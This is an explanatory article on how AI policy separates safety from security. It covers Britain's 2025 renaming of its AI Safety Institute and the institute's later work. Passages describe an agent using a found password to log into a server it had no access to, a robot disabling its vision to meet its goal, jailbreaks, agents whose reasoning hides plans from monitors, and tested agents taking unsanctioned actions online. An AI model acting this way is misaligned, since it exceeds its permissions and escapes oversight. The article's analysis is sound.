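# Safety and security in the names of AI institutes and laws, in English and other languages

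## What English separates with the words safety and security

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither word.

Both governments had set up these bodies to study the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. English speakers often treat safety and security as near-synonyms, and some languages use one word for both, such as *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian. But engineers and treaty negotiators have long distinguished the two. How much an institution's task changes when one word replaces the other depends on how their meanings differ.

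In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, usually unintended harm. Security means the protection of systems, people or assets against deliberate attack, abuse or unauthorised access. Officials who say that an AI body works on security often mean national security, the protection of a state and its population against serious threats.

Four more terms describe what can go wrong. An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. A misaligned system may cause an accident, but many accidents have more ordinary causes, such as a gap in the training data, and a misaligned system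 may do no harm for a long time. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of a robot whose objective is an environment free of messes, and which disables its own vision so that it finds none. The robot has not malfunctioned, because it has met its objective as written, but the objective was wrong.

### Intent

The most common way to separate the two words is by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering intentional harm. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) base a vocabulary for the whole AI field on this distinction. They define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids unintended harmful outcomes for individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's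 resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack.

Their example comes from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line, along with a checksum S = CRC(m), a short number computed from the message. Bob receives some message m′, computes CRC(m′) and compares the result with S. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob will know that something went wrong. Now suppose Eve, who wants Bob to believe something false, can also tamper with the line. Anyone can compute a checksum, so she can send Bob her own message with the correct checksum, and the numbers will match. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), computed with a secret key k that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change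 the message, but without k she cannot produce the matching code.

In both halves of the example, the damage is that Bob reads a message Alice did not write. The halves differ only in the cause of that damage, and which tool works depends on the cause.

According to Qi and colleagues, the general reason is that accidents and attacks call for different calculations. Accidents tend to occur at fairly stable rates, so with enough data an engineer can estimate how likely each kind of failure is and reduce the average loss. In symbols, the engineer minimises E[L(x)], the expected loss over situations x drawn from a fixed distribution. An attacker instead picks the worst x he can find, so the defender has to minimise max L(x), the largest loss within the attacker's reach. An attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million times.

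Safety and security also differ in what counts as success. Security researchers tend to reject a defence as soon as one attack gets past it, but a filter that determined attackers can bypass may still prevent much accidental harm. Qi and colleagues concede that the line between hostile and innocent use is blurred in practice, since some people give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

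### Direction of harm

Engineers of aircraft, reactors and other critical systems also distinguish safety from security without considering motive. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper for a conference that the British institute held while it still had "Safety" in its name, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that safety is about the harm a system may do to its environment, and security about the harm the environment may do to the system. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, similarly defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside" from the units under consideration.

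Under this test, safety covers much that an intent test would exclude. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety analysis to cover harm that starts with a fault inside the system, such as a language model's confident falsehoods, and harm that starts with a rogue user. They use the word "unintended" when they explain the traditional sense of safety, but since they count rogue users among the sources of harm, they presumably mean unintended by the designer.

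Bloomfield and Rushby also trace the failures of traditional safety engineering to the requirements themselves. They say that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The robot with its vision off is a similar case. A system can meet its specification exactly and still harm its surroundings, and critical-systems engineers have always called this a safety problem.

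The direction test is hard to apply when one harm leads to another. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, calls the test useful but incomplete. Zhao (赵, 2026) points out in *此安全非彼安全* that a cyberattack on a medical device can result in a wrong dose for a patient, and that an emergency maintenance password, which engineers add for safety, gives an intruder a way in. In the first case, an outsider harms the system and the system then harms someone else, so whoever classifies the event has to decide which of the two harms to consider.

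The distinction between safety and security also underlies a dispute over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its rules. Critics of jailbreak research say that a model's instructions for a bomb are naive and impractical, so nobody is in danger. Qi and colleagues answer that, from a security view, the guardrail itself needs protecting, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a failure whether or not anyone can build the bomb. Both sides can be right, because the critics are assessing the danger to people outside the system, while the security researchers are assessing whether the system withstands attack.

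### What needs protection

The two words can also differ in whether they refer to protecting people, assets or the state. International standards come closest to drawing the line this way. ISO and IEC, the two worldwide federations that write technical standards, publish *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, for everyone who drafts a safety standard. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context on the basis of society's current values, so the definition of safety includes a judgement about values.

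Guide 51's definition of safety does not mention intent. Drafters of standards also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The guide's examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, which suggests clumsy use more than criminal use, but the wording does not exclude a criminal whose behaviour is easy to predict.

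The same ISO/IEC guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers are likely to take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains.

For security the usual reference is another standard, ISO/IEC 27000, which defines a narrower concept. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft of the sixth edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people do not get the information, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. The third edition of 2014, as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Information Security* entry, has the same definition, with a note that properties such as authenticity and accountability can also be involved.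 ISO/IEC (2026) published the sixth edition in July 2026 under the same title as the draft, and according to its foreword the standard is no longer a terminology document.

The draft does not require an attacker either. Its list of threats runs from espionage and sabotage to human error, fire, flood and climate change. A river that floods a server room is therefore an information security problem, although someone who sorted by intent alone would call it a safety problem. People often use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, and Lin and colleagues have good reasons to recommend doing so, but neither of these two standards makes that distinction.

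Neither "safety" nor "security" by itself refers to the state. When a government speaks of national security, the thing at risk is the country, and the size of a threat can matter more than its origin. On that reading, a large enough accident would also be a matter of national security.

### How "AI safety" came to include misuse

In AI policy, the word "safety" has a wider sense than any of these. Bloomfield and Rushby, who write from outside the AI field, observe that people in the field use it to cover a wide range of harms.

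Lin and colleagues trace the habit to the mid-2000s, when writers on AI safety were concerned with hypothetical machines far more capable than people. They wanted to protect humanity from such machines, whatever made them dangerous, and had little reason to treat human attackers separately. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, emphasized accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects, and treated security as a separate but closely related field. Models later became capable and common enough to attract criminals and propagandists. The list of risks grew, and part of the field kept using "safety" for all of them. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gravity of the worst scenarios, up to human extinction, helped to give "AI safety" its prominence and breadth in international discussion.

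The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 uses safety as a broad umbrella term. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote it with support from the British government, which took the word "safety" out of its own institute's name weeks later. As Lin and colleagues quote it, the report counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. It covers cyber offence and disinformation under that heading, so a fraudster's chatbot would be a safety problem. It uses security more narrowly, to mean resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code, so the theft of that chatbot would be a security problem.

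The broad word "safety" did not ensure that accidents got much attention. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments. Bloomfield and Rushby, who judge the commitments from the standpoint of critical-systems engineering, read them as concentrating on existential risks that malicious users might create with future systems. They object that mediocre AI can do serious damage without any malicious user, for instance through unemployment, worse work in many jobs and a flood of poor information that erodes trust in institutions. By their account, misuse had become central to some "safety" documents before any government renamed its institute.

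### How the research communities grew apart

The umbrella term also covers two groups of researchers, one in safety and one in security, with little shared history. Qi and colleagues describe how the groups came to differ, starting with examples from outside AI. In aviation, safety staff enforce standards for aircraft and operating procedures, while security staff screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors. In nuclear negotiations, safety meant preventing accidents and security meant preventing malicious acts. This distinction mattered in practice because the United States could share safety technology with other countries more easily than information about security, which might expose weak points in its own systems.

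American funding for AI research followed the same division. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that kind of research in a programme on robustness against deception. The National Institute of Standards and Technology lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to transport and healthcare for models of safety, and to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

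Researchers never agreed on which term is broader. Qi and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks and others, who in 2021 treated many security problems as part of machine learning safety, and Joseph Thacker, a security specialist, who in 2023 treated safety as part of AI security. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, preferred to treat alignment, system safety and security as three distinct concepts.

To show how one concept can crowd out the other, Qi and colleagues counted both words in Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama models. "Safety" appears 299 times, while "security" appears five times, always in a general context. A word count is crude evidence, since a text can discuss attacks at length under the heading of safety. Their example from medicine is better. American makers of medical devices already worked under a risk framework for safety, but this was not enough to get cybersecurity explicitly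 considered. The Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance on it in 2014, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2022.

Their main worry in 2024 was that this would happen again. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume that security was included, while officials accustomed to the older distinction read the word narrowly and left security out. They also saw that the opposite mistake was possible. An organisation focused on strong attackers may neglect cheap measures that a determined adversary could get around, even though they would make accidents less likely.

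### Four cases

The three tests give the same result in simple cases but different results in others. The table sorts four events by each test. Model weights, in the second row, are the numbers a model acquires in training, which are needed to run it. An agent, in the fourth row, is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | What needs protection |
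|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong drug dose (accident) | Nobody meant harm: safety | The system harms a user: safety | A patient: safety |
| A thief copies model weights (attack on the system) | Deliberate: security | An outsider harms the system: security | The developer's asset: security |
| A criminal obtains help with fraud (misuse) | Deliberate: security | The system's output harms outsiders: safety | The victims: safety. The state, if officials treat such crime as a national threat: national security |
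| An agent exceeds its instructions to reach its goal (misalignment) | No person meant harm: safety. If the agent itself counts as an adversary: security | The agent harms its surroundings: safety. For the owner of a system that it enters: security | Depends on what the agent damages: people, assets or the state |

The wrong dose is a safety matter and the theft is a security matter in both columns. The fraud is a security matter by intent, because a criminal acts on purpose, but a safety matter by the direction of harm, because the harm runs from the system to people who may never have used it.

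Lin and colleagues do not fully settle whether preventing intentional misuse counts as security. They formally define security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A criminal who gets a model to write a persuasive letter to pensioners just by asking has attacked none of these. Yet in their survey of applications, they class preventing intentional misuse, such as generating disinformation, as security. Their definition covers such misuse only when the criminal has to trick the model first, for example with a jailbreak.

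The difference between safety and security can affect a company's legal liability. Qi and colleagues caution that the law is unsettled, but note that an American court might hold a company liable if it had installed no guardrails and its model caused tangible harm. If the company had followed best practice and users got around the guardrails, the users' actions might break the causal link between the company and the harm.

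The disobedient agent is harder still to classify. Suppose someone asks an agent to finish a piece of software by the evening. The agent lacks access to a server it needs, finds a colleague's password in an old file and logs in. No person meant this to happen, and Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem, because they count misaligned objectives among non-malicious failures. But the intent test relies on the assumption that intentions belong to people. In Zhao's account, the typical sources of safety risk differ from "an intentional, goal-directed and adaptive adversary". The agent is goal-directed, and if it tries a second password when the first one fails, it is adaptive too. An engineer can leave open whether it intends anything and still notice that it searches for gaps, as Eve does. An estimate of how often gaps open by chance is therefore little help in predicting how often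 the agent will get through.

The direction of harm does not determine whether an incident is a safety or a security problem, because direction depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". The agent's developer sees harm going outward, while the server's owner sees a break-in from outside. The owner's staff will treat it as a security breach whether a person or a program typed the password.

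An institution with "security" in its name can therefore study the fraud case while using the word in its ordinary sense. It can study the agent case if its staff are willing to treat an AI system as a possible adversary, or if they think the state is at risk. The wrong drug dose is a safety matter by every test in the table, so a security institute would need some other reason to study it.

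## Why the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a task much wider than security. A week before the launch, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the most extreme risk as humanity losing control of AI completely, and called it very unlikely.

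The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." Its "Evaluation priorities" box lists four areas for testing. Tests of dual-use capabilities would measure how much a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation. Tests of societal impacts would look for biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. Tests of system safety and security would measure how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. Tests for loss of control would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

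This plan covered misuse, attacks on the system and misalignment, but it did not name ordinary unreliability. The word "accidents" appears under loss of control, but a chatbot giving the wrong drug dose fits none of the four headings well.

### Three texts from February 2025

The Labour government that had replaced Sunak's Conservatives announced the new name on 14 February 2025 in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. According to the release, the name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and the release does not mention loss of control.

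Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave a broader account in Munich the same day. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

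Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He kept the warning about the models themselves almost word for word but dropped the sentence about catastrophe.

| Point | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Letter, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber-attacks and crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
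| Bias and freedom of speech excluded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risks from the models themselves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control by name | No | Yes, as "catastrophic" | No |
| Claim that the work "won't change" | Yes | No | No |
| Public expectations as a reason | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where work on bias will go | No | No | Yes |
| Some results for allies and not the public | No | Yes | No |

These differences affected the first news reports. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI "running amok". *Fortune* first posted the article around midnight British time, before the speech. This was a reasonable inference from the press release, but the speech contradicted it later the same day. When a peer asked about the institute's powers that October, the minister Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, still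 listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its research topics, alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

When Kyle said in the speech that a security risk is a security risk "no matter where it comes from", he was talking about countries, not about whether the risk comes from an accident or an attack. In the next sentences he praised American companies for taking security seriously, and said that he had told the institute to test models from anywhere, open or closed.

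### The reasons the government gave

Kyle's first explanation in Munich was that the new name matches "what most people would expect" of such an institute, and he made the same point to Onwurah. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, claimed the opposite. In a statement that Mark Say quotes in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Neither man cited a survey in these remarks, so their claims about the public don't carry much weight.

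The press release gives more space to economic growth. In it, the UK government argues that the institute helps to contain serious risks, which gives the public more confidence in AI, so more firms adopt it and the economy grows. But growth is a reason to have the institute under either name. In 2023, the government made nearly the same argument for the old name when it wrote that improving the *safety* of advanced AI would "pave the way" for adoption.

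Ministers may still have dropped "safety" from the name because they thought the word had come to suggest holding AI back. Some of Kyle's remarks that week suggest this. In a statement to Axios (2025) he called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", and in Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and assured companies that the institute's tests were no barrier to the market. In a Lords debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell complained that the government had renamed the institute and shifted its language "from 'safety' to 'growth'". Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, answered his question about safeguards in a planned testing scheme for AI products but did not address the name.

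National security fits the new name best, since the government also brought in new partners from that field. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers were inconsistent about whether the emphasis on security was new. In the press release, the government said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that they would "continue to be a driving principle".

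### Whether the work had always been security

Kyle's best-known assurance is similarly ambiguous. In the UK government's press release, he said the institute's work "won't change", but promised a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. The release also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and how to stop abusers from producing them. Kyle said in Munich that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks it online, had quadrupled in a year. The team added to the institute's work, while the institute's written mandate no longer included bias.

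Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, went further than Kyle, saying in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The UK government's introduction to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where it launched the institute, gives his claim some support. The government chose two subjects for the summit, misuse and loss of control, and left wider social harms mostly to other international bodies, while denying that it meant to minimise them. Both subjects fit the new name if security means national security and a large enough accident counts as a threat to the nation.

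Hogarth's claim is fair as a description of emphasis, but other evidence shows that the AI Safety Institute's scope was never limited to security. When it launched, he spoke in the UK government's announcement of work "to advance AI safety", and officials promised tools to check training data for bias. In its third progress report, the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. Meyer points out that the institute had also invited grant applications on the topics it was now giving up.

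A spokesperson for the technology department went further, telling UKTN, a British technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". The claim about bias is hard to defend, because the previous government's 2023 policy paper lists biased outputs in a box headed "Evaluation priorities". The four areas in that box also include disinformation and manipulation, but nothing called freedom of speech.

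Kyle defended the exclusion in Munich by saying that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", and should not decide what counts as bias. His argument has some merit, since people disagree about how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and on what grounds. But staff can measure whether a model rates men's job applications above equally good ones from women, and let ministers decide how large a gap is acceptable. They already do something similar with weapons, reporting what a model can do while others decide how much risk the country should tolerate.

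### Objections, and where the work on bias went

Birtwistle objected mainly that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias without saying who would take over that work. He pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report*, which Kyle cited for risks from the models themselves, also treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He also wanted someone to study AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment.

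The department's spokesperson replied that the government "remains committed to tackling bias in AI" by supporting the market and regulators. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that his department dealt with bias through AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly) and initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

That scheme was small and already a year old. In February 2024 the UK government's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced* put its funding at just over £465,000, for four projects. According to the government's later findings, the Open University worked on fairness in higher education, the Alan Turing Institute built a toolkit for firms that use language models in finance, King's College London worked on early warnings of cardiac arrest in hospital wards, and the company Coefficient Systems worked on software that screens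 CVs. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the challenge had "recently concluded". In November her colleague Kanishka Narayan (2025), in an answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed mainly to existing equality and data protection law and the regulators who enforce it.

Kyle's answer therefore covered bias in particular products better than bias in frontier models. The 2023 plan was to test the models themselves, before and after release. Neither the four projects nor the regulators' ordinary work amounts to such testing, and Kyle named no other body that would do it.

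Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in London, objected on different grounds. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, told UKTN that the change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was concerned about transparency, and argued that if the government stopped asking what data goes into models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms. The spokesperson's reply to UKTN covered bias, freedom of speech and national security but not training data, even though in 2023 the government had wanted tools to examine it.

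The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried that the new UK institute would be bad at security. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, noted that AI companies were starting to offer frontier models for defence and intelligence work. These models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate this. But she warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would clear the systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

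The government did not respond to Khlaaf's point about independence in any of its February texts. In Munich, Kyle described partnerships with the leading companies as the basis of the institute's work. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, which covered public services and scientific research. Still, in 2023 the government had said that its role was to provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which is what Khlaaf was asking for.

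Not everyone wanted the wider remit back. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the remit was still too narrow, but for a different reason. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, the Center's head of British and European digital policy, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. Two American advocacy groups cared less about the name than about the work. Chris MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* advises American policymakers not to waste time on names, as long as their own institute addresses technical faults as well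 as misuse.

### Results for allies

In the Munich speech, Kyle told the institute to test models from every country, then added, "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies." That sentence drew less comment than the exclusion of bias, though it may matter as much to anyone outside government.

In 2023 the UK government promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. The word "appropriately" allowed the institute to keep some findings secret, and few people would want a government to publish a working method for making a nerve agent. Kyle's sentence did not include the public among the recipients, although in the same speech he disclosed that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards, and that models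 had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions.

He did not repeat the restriction in writing. His statement to Parliament on 24 February includes the promise to share research with allies but does not mention withholding it from the public. His letter to Onwurah mentions neither.

### Whether the change was meant to please Washington

Many observers suspected that the new name was meant to appeal to the United States. On 11 February, three days before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That day Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries had signed. Axios, which learned of the new name from unnamed sources, reported it alongside Vance's speech, and Meyer thought it appeared to be part of a strategy of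 "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) adds that Politico had found several wording changes on the institute's website that matched Vance's themes.

The government denied that Washington had influenced its refusal to sign the declaration. A Downing Street spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. In a letter to a fellow peer that July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

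Part of the denial is hard to believe. According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, the prime minister's spokesperson said on the Tuesday that Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position". American objections were public by the day before, when Kyle told Politico that the United States was an "unignorable force". But the refusal to sign does not show why the government renamed the institute. It might have done both in one week to please Trump, or because it thought AI policy had neglected national security.

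There is more direct testimony about a related decision, the delay of a planned AI bill. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) relays a report in *The Guardian* in which anonymous Labour sources said that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Onwurah said that her committee had asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. If the sources were right, American opinion was shaping British AI policy that month. But they were talking about the bill, and Axios reports nothing from its own sources about why the institute was renamed.

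*The UK in the AI regulation debate*, from Queen Mary University of London, casts doubt on the idea that Washington's influence explains the unsigned declaration and the delayed bill, and looks for domestic causes. Possible domestic causes are easy to find for the renaming too. The government had published a growth plan for AI in January, before Vance spoke. A new team with the Home Office and a partnership with a defence laboratory would also be hard to arrange in the three days between his speech and the renaming. But ministers could have seen the American change coming, since Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safeguards within days of returning to office.

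In the same week that Vance dismissed worries about safety, Kyle also told defence officials in Munich that loss of control must be avoided "at all costs", a message that Washington would not have asked for. The phrase "freedom of speech" is better evidence of American influence, because it had no obvious source in the institute's own mandate and Vance had just warned in Paris against turning American AI into a tool for censorship. The timing and the wording make it likely that ministers at least knew how the new name would sound in Washington. They may have chosen it for that reason, but no one involved has confirmed this on the record.

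## What the British institute has worked on since the renaming

By December 2026 the AI Security Institute had worked under its new name for nearly two years, long enough to test Peter Kyle's promise that its work "won't change". Whether the promise held depends on the kind of risk: misuse, misalignment and loss of control, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, or accidents in ordinary use.

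The AI Security Institute says on its home page that it has over 100 technical staff, but not how many work on each subject, so staff numbers help little with the comparison. Its publications are a better guide. However, the institute declines in its research agenda to give details of its work on dual-use science, meaning knowledge that can serve both peaceful purposes and weapons, so a count of published studies would underestimate its work on misuse.

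### Misuse

Work on misuse was central before the renaming and has grown since. In the institute's founding policy paper, the UK government argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The institute still works on that basis. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it helps Britain's national security agencies identify and prepare for new threats, and also publishes research.

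The criminal misuse team was the one clear addition in February 2025. Its first subject, child sexual abuse material, is now in the institute's research agenda. The institute calls ways to combat this material an "emerging area" that it is exploring for both proprietary and open-source models.

Hacking gets more attention in the institute's public work. In one study, its staff compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. People who download a model can try to strip out its safeguards, so the gap is roughly how long a dangerous skill stays under a company's control. Although Kyle said in Munich that Britain could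 not discuss test results publicly, the institute named the models in this study and published the result.

Some critics had expected a sharper turn towards defence. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the American research group the AI Now Institute, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The AI Security Institute's leadership gave that reading some support for a while, since its interim director, still listed in June 2026, was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But much of what the institute has published since the renaming has little to do with defence.

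### Misalignment and loss of control

The institute kept studying loss of control after the renaming. Its home page lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" as solutions it wants to advance. AI researchers use "control" to mean methods that keep a system from doing harm even if its aims are wrong.

In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund with an initial £15 million for outside research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. By June 2026, the institute reported over £15 million in grant funding for research into solutions, which may include grants outside the project.

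AI policy writers Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute should avoid "becoming a research funder", because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it could easily overstretch them. This argument is weaker for alignment than for most subjects, since judging proposals in a young field takes the kind of specialists the institute has already hired.

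The institute's own researchers have concentrated on monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI system, the monitor, watches another, the agent, at work. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its written reasoning about its next steps, and tries to stop it before it causes harm. "Monitorability" is how well monitors can catch a particular system. The institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. For example, if an agent's written reasoning no longer reveals its plans, a monitor has only the actions to go by, and some harmful actions look harmless until the last step.

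In the same post, the researchers write that "Alignment is not solved" and conclude that people need to be able to see what agents are doing and to reconstruct incidents afterwards. They had published a longer paper in May 2026 on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The 2023 plan was to find out whether models could deceive their operators. In the later work, the researchers treat such behaviour as a practical possibility and study whether anyone would notice it.

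### Persuasion, bias and everyday errors

Kyle's promise did not hold for all of the institute's work on society, since its mandate no longer includes bias, though it still includes manipulation. The institute ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published the results in the journal *Science*.

The institute probably kept studying persuasion because ministers could describe it as a threat to the country. In the press release on the new name, Kyle said the institute would protect citizens from people who use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". That description covers a chatbot that shifts many voters' opinions but not a biased model, although biased models also harm people.

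The institute now describes its subject as the risks that AI poses to "national security and public safety". "Public safety" is broad enough to include a chatbot that gives patients wrong doses, but none of the three pieces of work featured on the institute's home page is about everyday errors. They are the comparison of open and closed models, the persuasion study and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Part of the research agenda could help with such errors indirectly, since the institute is developing more accurate ways to measure what models can do, and a hospital testing a chatbot also needs accurate measurement. But the institute focuses on frontier systems and their most serious risks.

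| Kind of harm | Plans and work before February 2025 | Plans and work since |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of help with cybercrime, weapons and disinformation | More work on hacking; a criminal misuse team; unpublished work on dual-use science |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Tests for deception, self-copying and resistance to intervention | Research on monitoring, alignment and control; the Alignment Project |
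| Harms to society | Tests for bias, discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation | Research on persuasion continues; bias is no longer in the mandate |
| Accidents in ordinary use | No separate area of testing | No separate area, although "public safety" could include them |

The institute dropped little work on ordinary accidents after the renaming, because its original plan had included hardly any. Its work on misalignment may have grown more because of changes in the technology than because of ministers' decisions, since by 2026 agents were misbehaving in tests.

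### Two tests of agents in 2026

The first of two such results comes from the institute's own testing. In 122 runs in July 2026, it found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were a random sample of what such agents do, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. The exact share matters less than the fact that the agents acted on the live internet, where strangers' systems are within reach.

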